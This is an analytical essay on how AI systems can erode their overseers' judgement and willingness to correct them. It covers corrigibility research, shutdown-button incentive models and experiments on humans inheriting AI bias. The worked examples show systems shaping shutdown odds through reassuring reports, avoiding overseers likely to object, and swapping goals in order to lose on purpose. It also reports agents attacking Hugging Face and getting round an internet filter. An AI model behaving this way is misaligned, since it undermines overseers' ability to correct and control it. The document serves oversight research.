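Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that assisted judgment works, because an overseer can become more accurate by copying a good system's answers. Researchers also need to count the mistakes that overseers catch and the good work that they wrongly reject.

Researchers could give professional reviewers real work containing planted faults that only the researchers know about. Some reviewers would work alone, some would see the AI's answer and reasons, and some would also read a debate about it. For half of the debate group, developers would keep retraining the debaters on those reviewers' verdicts for several months. The faults would include some that the reviewers overlook and some that they notice but have come to excuse. The researchers would then repeat the test with harder work and stronger systems.

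If reviewers with retrained debaters kept catching more faults than reviewers who saw only the AI's answer, the objection that assistants inherit the fault would be much weaker. If only the debaters that hadn't been retrained helped, assisted judgment would work only until training taught the assistants to exploit it. Reviewers might also catch faults they used to overlook but still excuse the ones they no longer minded, which would mean the assistants had improved the reviewers' attention without changing their standards.

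## Whether a system is still correctable when its overseers no longer want to correct it

Overseers who see a fault but no longer mind it won't order a correction, even if the system would not resist one. Suppose a school board uses an AI system to choose which pupils get extra help, and can always switch it off. The system is good at finding pupils who disrupt lessons but misses quiet ones who have fallen behind. At first, the chance that board members will object to this fault and switch the system off is 40% a year.

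The system's reports are clear and popular, and they focus on average test scores, which are rising. After a few years, the members have come to think that the purpose of extra help is to raise the average. The chance that they will use the switch has dropped to 5% a year, although nobody has altered the switch.

*chance of correction = chance that the overseers order it × chance that the system obeys*

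The system always obeys an order to correct it, so an engineer who tested the switch would get the same perfect result under the original board and the later one. But the later board is less likely to give that order, so the yearly chance of correction falls from 40% to 5%. A system that ignored half its orders but left the board's views alone would have a 20% chance, four times as high. If the chances stay the same from year to year, the fault has about an 8% chance of surviving five years under the original board and a 77% chance under the later one.

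### The ban on manipulation

Researchers saw early on that obedience would not be enough. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, the paper in which MIRI developed the idea, set four minimum conditions for a corrigible system:

1. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers.
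4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

The school board's system meets the first condition. It also meets the second, read literally, because it never tries to change anyone's mind. *Human Control* forbids "inappropriately" influencing the overseer, which covers more cases, but someone still has to decide which influence is inappropriate.

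Obedience is easier to define than manipulation because someone can test it by pressing the button and watching what happens. Manipulation depends on how a person came to believe something. Soares and colleagues point out that defining it as anything that makes a shutdown less likely would include innocent behaviour. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make a new subsystem obey shutdown commands, and its programmers might then, with good reason, feel less need to shut the agent down.

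Adding a penalty for manipulation doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate. An agent that still gains from its programmers' false beliefs has a reason to look for strange ways of influencing them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues want a system that has no such incentive. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns the bread, when the designer should fix the heating instead.

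They show how hard this is with a simple model of a shutdown button. In a made-up version, a system earns 10 points for normal work and *c* points for shutting down on command. It could spend 1 point's worth of effort on a reassuring presentation that cuts the chance of shutdown from 40% to 5%. Its expected scores are:

*plain presentation: 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × c*

*reassuring presentation: 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × c*

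The reassuring presentation scores higher whenever *c* is below about 7.3. Making shutdown very rewarding creates the opposite problem, because the system might behave badly on purpose to get its programmers to press the button. If it could raise the chance of shutdown from 40% to 75% by giving up a point, it would gain by doing so once *c* passed about 10.7.

Utility indifference adjusts the reward for shutdown so that the system expects the same total reward whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. The system then won't give up even a little reward to change the odds of a press. Soares and colleagues prove that the system acts exactly as if nobody will ever press the button, until it learns whether someone has.

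This removes one motive for epistemic capture, but capture can still happen as a side effect. Suppose the reassuring presentation carries no penalty and earns 11 points instead of 10 because the board likes it. An indifferent system will choose it for the extra point. The presentation also makes the board less likely to use the switch, but that doesn't affect the system's choice.

Indifference has other flaws. The system won't accept even a slight inconvenience to ensure that new machinery it builds will also shut down. It can also gain by arranging when the button gets pressed. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But if the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values that plan at 10. By the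 same logic, if its programmers tended to shut it down after what it considered very good news, it would have an incentive to change that tendency.

The more recent *Corrigibility Transformation* makes progress on obedience by describing a way to turn nearly any goal into a version that accepts updates, without sacrificing performance. But it covers only updates that people request through designated channels, so it doesn't address the case of the school board, which has stopped requesting any.

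### Goals that a system learns from people it can influence

So far the system has had a fixed goal and a separate button. Many systems instead learn what to pursue from people's answers, so influencing the people also changes the goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that keep learning their goal while they act on it. In its running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer. The child would earn 10 points as a banker if that were the right goal, but only 1 as a doctor.

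Before it acts, such an agent can work out how likely it is to end up with each possible goal. Averaging the goals, weighted by those chances, gives the goal it expects to learn. A learning process is "unriggable" if this average stays the same whatever the agent does, and "riggable" if the agent can shift it. A stricter condition, "uninfluenceable", means that the goal depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not create.

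| What the parents would say | What the choice of parent does | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|
| The mother would say banker, the father doctor | It decides the career | Riggable |
| Each answer is a separate coin toss | It can change the career, but not the average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Both would give the same answer | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |

The middle case is less safe than it sounds. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent whose goal depends on a coin toss, so that it should try to win with whichever colour it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals. The swap doesn't change the average goal, but it means the agent will always aim to make its opponent win. The agent will choose the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

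In simulations of the career example, a riggable agent behaved oddly in two cases. In the first, it knew that the mother would say banker but still went to ask her, because only her actual answer could settle its goal. This wasted time, so it scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. In the second, it knew that both parents would say doctor, so it avoided them and went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 under its own undecided goal, but −0.1 under the goal its parents would have given it, where it could have scored 0.9.

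The second result is more worrying for overseers. A system that expects an unwelcome answer may do better by never asking. The school board's system might raise the subject of quiet pupils with the finance committee instead of the parents' panel, or with nobody. The board could then fail to order a correction even though its members' views hadn't changed.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their suggested remedy with an agent whose goal is whatever someone would have written in an envelope had they never turned the agent on. The agent can't influence that goal, just as it couldn't influence one written an hour ago. If its goal were instead whatever the envelope will say in an hour, it could write its own. With the goal they suggest, the agent can still write a note, but it can't learn anything about the goal from what it wrote.

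For the school board, this would mean following the judgment members would have reached without the system. Somebody would have to estimate that judgment, which would get harder every year. Following it would also mean ignoring anything useful the members had learned from the system. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward for corrigibility, because overseers usually want to be able to change their instructions as they go.

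### Which version of a person should count

An instruction can also conflict with a later one from the same person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Obeying her now means disobeying her earlier instruction, and the rule "accept correction" doesn't settle whether the earlier or the later Alice has the authority to correct the assistant.

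The difficulty grows when the assistant helped cause the change. In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him the theories. Once he has become one, he enjoys them and sincerely approves of being shown them, so the system earns 100 points each time after that. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they happen, converting him produces a net gain from the third time onwards.

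Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment a system should try to satisfy.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in old views that the person would have outgrown |
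| What the person would have thought without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their views, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
| The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter it | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| The person's about the next step only | Some influence pays off at once, as clickbait does |
| One version that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and the system may still push the person away from it |
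| Every version the person could become | Permits only what all of them prefer to inaction, which may be nothing |

They think ordinary RLHF resembles the second row, since raters judge a reply after reading it, when it has already influenced them. The third row would be a poor remedy for Bob if training had begun after he became a conspiracy theorist, because the system would then work to keep him one, even if he started to have doubts.

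Each of the eight answers either allows influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be of much use. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what is best for someone whose preferences change. They are still cautiously hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

They also point out that the same approval scores that describe Bob's conversion can describe influence most people would welcome. A child might hate her first swimming lesson and love every lesson after it. Someone who knew only the scores couldn't tell the swimming teacher from the conspiracy feed, so telling capture from learning requires other information.

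### Christiano's case that approval keeps people informed

In an essay also called *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) argued that a system seeking approval would avoid most of these problems without special machinery. People want to know what their AI systems are doing, and they don't want to be misled or lose control. A system that tries to satisfy its overseer's current preferences will try to satisfy these too. It turns off when she presses the button because she wants it to.

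Christiano envisioned a system that chooses an action by predicting how its overseer would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did this?" If the action works only by misleading her, she would plainly object. Christiano thought the system could easily predict this, because judging whether a plan misleads someone is simpler than inventing a plan that does. Any system clever enough to deceive its overseer should therefore also be able to foresee her objection.

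He also expected a system to help correct small errors in its model of what its overseer wants, because even a slightly wrong model would include her wish to have it corrected. He called this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that many imperfect starting points lead to acceptable results. He thought this approach was safer than giving a system the overseer's long-term values and hoping it would accept correction in order to serve them, since a small error in those values could make the system and its overseer adversaries.

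Christiano acknowledged that a learned predictor might fail in unfamiliar situations, and treated that as a separate problem. A more serious limit here is the condition in his own claim that such a system will be corrigible "if we want it to be".

Suppose the school board's system works this way and considers moving the figures on quiet pupils to an appendix. In its first year, it predicts that the members would object, so it leaves the figures where they are. By the fifth year, the members regard those figures as clutter and would welcome the move. The system predicts this correctly and moves them, which shortens the report. It has told no lies, but the preference that once kept the board informed no longer does so.

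Part of Christiano's argument still holds. The members would probably still object to a plan described as "make the board care less about quiet pupils", because people can lose a particular standard and still dislike being manipulated. His argument is strong when a system is considering an action precisely because it would mislead, but much weaker when every step looks like an improvement to the people approving it and nothing in the system represents the step as influence.

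The system's self-correction has the same limit, because it brings the system closer to what its overseers want now. If their standards have changed, the system will help them build systems that fit the new standards.

The timing of the overseer's approval also matters. Christiano's system estimates how she would feel about an action before taking it. If developers collect ratings afterwards, as they do in RLHF, an action can earn a high rating because it misled her.

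A commenter on the essay proposed aiming for what people would want if they knew about any deception and the system hadn't intentionally altered them, a stricter goal that resembles the third envelope. The commenter admitted that "intentionally" is hard to define, since a system may change people just by existing. Approval training can change overseers without the system intending it, so this goal would miss much of the influence that leads to capture.

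### Telling capture from learning

Perhaps the school board's members discovered that most quiet pupils catch up on their own and that extra help makes little difference to them. The fall from 40% to 5% would then show that the board had learned something, and holding members to their original view would be the mistake in the third row of the table.

Overseers who change their view of a system have learned something if different facts would have led them to a different view, and have been captured if they would have come to approve of the system whatever the facts were. This test is close to Armstrong and colleagues' idea of an uninfluenceable process, in which the result depends on the world and not on what the agent does.

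How often overseers switch a system off doesn't show whether it is still correctable. Imagine two boards that each review 100 versions of a system, seven of which have a fault that all the members would call serious. The first board switches off 60% of the faulty versions and 1% of the sound ones. The second switches off 5% of each. Both boards switch off about five versions, but only the first distinguishes faulty versions from sound ones. An outsider could detect this difference by planting faults in some versions and checking whether the board switches those off more often than the others.

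Planted faults are less useful when people disagree about what counts as a fault. The board would then need evidence that the system hadn't selected, such as a study by outside researchers of what happened to the quiet pupils it missed:

- If the pupils caught up, the board's new view was probably right, however its members came to hold it. Whether they would have changed their minds on different evidence is still worth checking.
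- If the pupils fell further behind and the members now order a correction, they had been misinformed but had kept their standard.
- If the pupils fell further behind and the members don't mind, their standard has changed. They may have a good reason, such as a more urgent use for the money, and people who have never relied on the system can judge whether it holds up.

The last case can remain hard even with perfect information, because reasonable people change their priorities. Carroll and colleagues' strictest test is whether every version of a person, before and after the change, would prefer the result to not having had the system. This test forbids too much to serve as a rule for what a system may do, but an institution could use it to flag changes for review. If the board's founding members would have been appalled by its current policy, someone other than the system and its current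 supporters should review the change.

Researchers could test Christiano's argument in a similar way. They would recruit two panels of officials and give one panel several months of reports that play down one harm, until its members stopped asking about it. Each panel would then train a copy of the same approval-seeking system, and the researchers would explain the deception at the end. If the misled panel's copy kept reporting the harm, and the panel began ordering corrections again, the overseers' wish to stay informed would be enough to protect them even after their standards had slipped. If that copy stopped reporting the harm while still obeying every order, Christiano's argument would hold only for overseers whose judgment was sound to begin with.

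### GPT‑4o's withdrawals and return

OpenAI's GPT‑4o shows what can happen when people resist the withdrawal of a system they like. OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May 2024. In April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter users, then withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's published guidelines explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of its launch tests measured it, and some expert testers were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI later called launching the update despite the testers' doubts "the wrong call".

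VentureBeat (2025) reported complaints that the updated model supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, then restored the earlier version. It also promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block future launches even when user tests looked good.

On 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT‑5 and removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, by a user who said GPT‑4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that complaints also filled an online question session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

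Altman gave way within days. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes him as saying the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT‑4o's qualities, even though GPT‑5 performed better in most ways. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported that the model was back by the following Wednesday. Attachment to GPT‑4o was only one cause of the protest. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, emphasizes another, the new component that decided which model would answer each question.

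On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative ideation elsewhere. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT‑4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Business and education customers could use GPT‑4o inside customized versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, when OpenAI retired it from every plan. Developers could still build on the model for the time being.

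The protesters were users, who could click, complain or cancel. Only OpenAI, as the overseer, could retrain the model or withdraw it. The April episode was a short lapse in oversight, because OpenAI's own standard was still intact.

In August, OpenAI's judgment doesn't seem to have changed, since Altman still thought GPT‑5 was better in most ways. The company reversed its decision because its customers objected. People who depend on a system can make it hard to remove, so an overseer can become less likely to carry out a decision even if its own beliefs haven't changed.

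The episode is weaker evidence about dangerous systems. In August, OpenAI was replacing an old product, and it might have held firm if it had been fixing a serious fault. It did eventually retire the model, but only after nearly everyone had stopped choosing it, so the retirement doesn't show what the company would do about a faulty model that most of its customers relied on.

We also don't know why people were so attached to GPT‑4o. Some may have missed the flattery, but others may have missed a familiar tool or better help with their writing. Experiments on whether users prefer sycophancy have had conflicting results. Nobody measured whether the model had changed what its users expected from good advice.

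The protest may also have influenced what OpenAI built next. Ticong reports that Altman promised users a warmer tone along with the old model's return. Warmth isn't the same as sycophancy, and OpenAI may simply have learned that GPT‑5 was too cold. It would be a good sign of this if OpenAI rejected a warmer version that users loved but that scored as more sycophantic on the company's own tests.

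## Whether captured judgment can be recovered

OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering GPT‑4o update within days because its staff still had their own idea of how the model should behave and still had the earlier version. An institution recovering from capture might have neither an independent idea of good behaviour nor an earlier version to return to.

Suppose a national food-safety agency uses an AI system to choose which factories to inspect and to draft the inspection reports. After relying on the system for ten years, the agency could lose all four conditions that a correction depends on.

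| What a correction needs | How the agency could lose it | What might restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the fault | It stops inspecting factories at random, so nobody sees the ones the system overlooks | A few weeks of random inspections |
| Someone wants it fixed | Staff come to think that safety means clean reports | People outside the agency who still care about illness, or an outbreak too big to explain away |
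| Someone has the power to fix it | It lets most of its inspectors go and signs a long contract | Money, new recruits and perhaps a new law |
| Someone knows what would be better | Nobody remembers how to plan inspections without the system | Old manuals, retired staff or a foreign agency that kept the skill |

Most of these losses can be reversed with effort, and staff who want to fix the fault will look for ways to do so. Losing the wish to fix it is worse, because staff then have no reason to reverse the other losses. But ministers, courts or the parents of sick children could still force the agency to act.

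Some losses are permanent. If the agency inspected no factories at random for ten years, nobody can find out later how many dirty ones it missed in that time. It can start random inspections again, but it can compare the first results only with figures from before it began using the system.

### Why capture might last

Christiano doubted that there would be a point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. *What failure looks like* adds that good safety work could delay recognition further. If people deal promptly with every small failure, they may never experience the medium-sized one that would persuade them to make a larger reform. The food agency might respond to each local outbreak by adding a rule to the system, and never ask whether the system should be choosing the factories.

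The agency also needs an independent standard to tell whether its own standards have slipped. Universities and neighbouring countries may not provide one, because by then the universities may teach from the system's reports and the neighbours may have bought the same system. If developers train the system's next version on inspectors' recent decisions, it will learn the standards that the previous version helped to create.

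People can become dependent on AI before it is ready to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a human skill because they expect AI to take it over. A student who expects AI to plan inspections will study something else, so an agency that later decides it wants human planners may find nobody to hire. People can also lose authority without noticing. Christiano's essay imagines military leaders who issue an order and find that their automated institutions ignore it.

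Finally, a company that recovers its judgment and slows down to use it could lose its customers to a rival that hasn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand over control, perhaps so far that they can't survive. Losing customers is less likely when they can see the benefits of better judgment. A food company can advertise that its products make fewer people ill, but a consultancy may have no way to show that its advice is slightly wiser.

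### Why it might not

Bacteria can make people ill even when an agency's inspectors report no problem, and the doctors who treat those people keep records that don't depend on the agency's idea of safety. A fault that causes harm recorded by outsiders will keep producing evidence that the agency has to explain. This protection is much weaker in education or justice, where people need a standard to judge whether an outcome was bad.

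History is also somewhat reassuring. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst past regimes relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. But they don't expect this limit to hold once AI does the work. If they are right, this limit protects people most early on, while institutions still need their cooperation.

People and institutions also differ. Suppose ten national agencies each have a 5% chance of finding a certain fault in a given year. If their chances are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one finds it that year. If they all use the same system and share its blind spot, the chance could be as low as 5%.

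Overseers can use old records, and people who have never used the AI system, to find out how their own judgment has deteriorated. For example, a food safety agency could consult inspections from before the system arrived to check whether it now passes factories it would once have closed. These records become less useful as food production changes, and they can't help an agency that thinks the old inspectors were too strict.

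Capture is permanent only if it reaches nearly everyone who could object and be heard, because a single group that has kept its judgment can bring about recovery if it has enough influence to persuade or overrule the others. How quickly and uniformly institutions adopt the same AI systems may therefore matter more than how deeply any one institution is captured.

### What people keep after the AI is switched off

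Experiments can test a small part of this by taking an AI system away and seeing whether people keep making its mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked participants to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. For half the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half the rule was reversed. All participants first had to pass a practice round.

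Some participants then saw a recommendation from a supposed AI system next to each sample. The recommendations were right on 50 of the first 60 samples but wrong on all ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. In the second experiment, everyone then classified another 25 samples without help. In the third, each participant classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without, some starting with the AI and others without it.

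The same researchers returned to the question in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), whose third experiment had 243 participants. This time the AI always got samples with 60% dark cells wrong. Two groups read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. One of them then used the AI, and the other never had it. A third group used the AI without reading the warning. The table gives error rates on samples with 60% dark cells.

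| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase, with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment: AI in the first phase | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, second experiment: never had AI | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment: AI in the first phase | 37% | 33% |
| 2026, third experiment: AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, third experiment: AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| 2026, third experiment: never had AI, with warning | 4% | 6% |

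People kept making some of the AI's errors in every comparison, but their recovery varied widely. In the second experiment of 2023, about half the errors disappeared as soon as the AI was removed. In the third, errors fell only slightly, and the drop wasn't statistically significant.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who had relied on the recommendations may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The third 2023 experiment fits the second explanation better, because errors didn't fall significantly during the 40 unaided samples. People also tended to follow the AI's bias on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where the rule they had learned during practice gave no answer.

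In that experiment, about 81% of participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes. They evidently found it easier to see that the system was unreliable than to identify which of their own answers had come from it. An overseer who says they know a system makes mistakes may still have adopted some of those mistakes.

The warning seems to have helped people recover more than it helped them resist. It made little difference while the AI was on, but afterwards the error rate of AI users who had read it no longer differed significantly from that of people who never had the AI. Their error rate of 15% also wasn't significantly lower than the 24% of AI users who had read no warning, so the benefit may be small. In the two earlier experiments of 2026, warnings made no significant difference to how people classified the ambiguous samples. That is discouraging for institutions, because overseers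 rely most on their own standards in cases the rules don't settle.

These results probably understate how well people could recover, because participants got feedback only during practice. Nothing that happened later could show them they were wrong, whereas an inspector would sometimes hear that a factory she had passed had made people ill. But the experiments may also make recovery look too easy. The whole task took about 13 minutes in the latest one, and participants had no career or reputation invested in the AI's answers. An experiment that short can't show how well people would judge the next morning, or after ten years of using the AI.

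*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) examines how such errors can grow as they pass between people and machines. In the main experiment, 50 people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and said whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

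A new group of 50 people, who showed no overall bias beforehand, then worked with the classifier. They gave their own answer before seeing the classifier's, so they couldn't simply copy it. Their rate of choosing "sad" still rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. People who worked with other people's answers rather than the classifier's showed no such increase.

The classifier amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers changed 3% of the correct labels to "sad", the classifier's bias was also 3 percentage points. When they gave it random labels with the same slight lean toward "sad", it labeled every group sad. A classifier that finds little pattern in its data can score best by always giving the more common answer. Shared errors may therefore grow most on questions where people's judgments are noisy, which are also the questions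 where an institution has the least to check those judgments against.

The same research is also evidence for recovery, because it shows that people can learn good judgment from a machine as well as bad. In another experiment, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Working with a program that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, and a follow-up found that accuracy kept improving with more practice. But the researchers knew the correct answers and built the accurate program themselves. Participants also thought the accurate program had influenced them more than a biased one, though the two effects were about equal in size.

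### When a group counts its own opinion twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this loop in a whole population. Many people try to estimate an unknown quantity, and each keeps taking new, slightly inaccurate measurements. An AI system combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result, which each person uses to update their own belief. The people treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions.

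Two numbers determine the outcome. One is how much weight the AI system gives to each person's stated belief, and the other is how much weight each person gives to the AI system's report. A weight of 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means discounting it to a tenth. The group locks in when:

*number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1*

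With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, one unit of confidence that everyone shares comes back from the AI as 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21 units. That shared confidence grows by 21% on every round trip, while new measurements add to people's confidence only at a steady rate, so the early opinions eventually outweigh everything learned later. With both weights at 0.09, only 0.81 units come back, so the influence of the early opinions fades and the group ends up at the truth.

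Above the threshold, Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will not settle on the true value, but even a tiny error counts as missing it. If the 100 people make independent errors, the errors in their early measurements will mostly cancel out, and they will become far too sure of a number that is nearly right. The danger is much greater if they all start with the same mistake, or if the facts change after they have stopped listening to new evidence. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI system learns from sources other than these people. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to discount each opinion more as a group gets larger.

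They then ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with views taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert that got its views from the group without the group knowing. On all four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the group began with varied opinions and ended close to one extreme. This shows the loop can work through ordinary language. But the copies received no new evidence, and copies of one model may agree more readily than people would.

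The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models through a free website. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year. They sorted the concepts people mentioned into a tree, from general to specific, and treated messages as less diverse if their concepts were closer together on the tree. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

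If the loop exists, diversity should fall over time, and the fall should steepen when OpenAI switches to a version trained on newer human data. The results were mixed:

- Diversity fell over time among people using GPT‑4 but rose among those using GPT‑3.5.
- On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes that the data covered. Some of the other measures didn't show this for every change.
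- Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less diversity after version changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

The timing is the most interesting part because most outside influences change gradually and wouldn't bend the trend on the day of a switch to a new version. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways, and people may use it for different things. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occur and call the evidence early-stage. The data record only what people typed, so they can't show that anyone's beliefs had become narrower, let alone false or hard to change.

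*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a later analysis, compares WildChat users with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and warns that the two groups differ enough that results from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user. The paper doesn't respond directly to Qiu and colleagues, but their argument assumes that WildChat resembles the use of OpenAI's models in general. If it doesn't, a loop between ordinary users and new versions might be stronger or weaker than WildChat suggests. The model explains how lock-in could happen, but the usage data don't settle whether it has begun.

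### What OpenAI's pauses tested

OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its most advanced models several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, which is some evidence of how well a leading developer can now correct itself. The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face of 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

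On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

In another incident, on 20 September, an agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT‑6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay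 within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

So OpenAI could still recognize a fault, wanted to fix it, and had the power to stop valuable work. It is less clear whether it knew what would be better. It said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, but it would make that judgment itself.

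Capture would also hardly hide faults like these. An agent that breaks into another company leaves a victim, and one that gets past an internet filter leaves a record. Recognizing these faults didn't require anyone to judge whether a subtle piece of analysis was misleading. The decision on GPT‑6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI acted on a failed test before releasing the model. But the test existed because people at OpenAI still thought it mattered whether a model stayed within its authorized scope. A captured overseer might have dropped the test, or decided that the model's unrequested actions were helpful initiative.

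### Safeguards compared

Institutions can prepare for recovery while their judgment is still sound. Each of the main safeguards protects a different part of the process.

| Safeguard | What it mainly protects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders check outcomes | Noticing a fault | Nobody records the harm, or the outcome measure becomes a target |
| Some judges never use the system | Wanting a correction | They miss good reasons for a change, or overseers ignore them |
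| The institution preserves baselines, such as graded archives and older versions | Knowing what would be better | The baselines go out of date |
| Staff regularly work without the system | Having the power to switch it off | It costs money, and competitors may skip it |
| Independent evaluators work inside the AI company | Noticing a fault early | They come to share the company's outlook |

In the third experiment in Vicente and Matute's 2023 paper, one group classified 40 samples without help and made errors on 7% of the difficult ones. Once they began using the AI, their error rate on such samples rose to 37%, as high as that of people who had used it from the start. Manual practice lets an institution manage without a system, but this result gives little reason to expect that such practice will stop people from following the system's mistakes. People who never had the AI made few errors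 throughout, which supports keeping some judges away from it.

The newest of these proposals is to have independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this on 12 September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it whatever others did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Such evaluators could see failed tests and unreleased models that outsiders never hear about.

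The evaluators would also spend their days among the people they evaluate, as the bank regulators in Kwak's account did. Short postings and pay from an independent body would reduce that risk. It would help even more if the evaluators regularly sent samples of work to judges who had never used the company's systems or met its staff. The evaluators' value would also depend on whether they could publish findings without the company's permission, and whether anyone had to act on those findings.

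Few of these safeguards help much when an overseer no longer wants to correct anything. Training methods such as MONA and debate have the same limit, because they may prevent influence or expose a fault but can't restore a standard that people have dropped. Overseers could partly address this by deciding in advance when to suspend a system. The food agency, for example, could adopt a rule that suspends its system if outside judges would have closed more than, say, 2% of the factories it passed. Captured officials could still repeal the rule, but they would have to do so openly, which might prompt questions about their reasons.

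If the agency makes 10,000 inspections a year, it could set aside just 5% of them for a separate team, which would inspect 500 randomly chosen factories without the AI system. This would keep the team in practice, give a yearly estimate of how many problems the system overlooks, and leave some inspectors whose standards the system hasn't shaped. Starting now would be far cheaper than rebuilding these skills from nothing after ten years.

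### Taking the system away and waiting

The most useful experiment would follow people for much longer after they stop using a system. Professional reviewers would spend a year with an assistant that consistently plays down one kind of harm, while a comparison group worked without AI. The researchers would then withdraw the assistant and randomly divide its users into three groups. One would simply carry on working, one would learn what had happened in the cases they had judged, and one would discuss old cases with the comparison group.

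The researchers would test everyone after a day, three months and a year. They would record whether reviewers spotted the harm, how serious they thought it was, and whether they wanted the assistant back unchanged. If the users' judgments returned to those of the comparison group without help, slow capture would be much less worrying. If they recovered only after seeing outcomes or talking to people in that group, institutions would need to preserve those sources of correction. If many users saw the harm and still didn't mind it after a year, the case that capture is permanent would be much stronger, unless people with no stake in the assistant found their reasons convincing.

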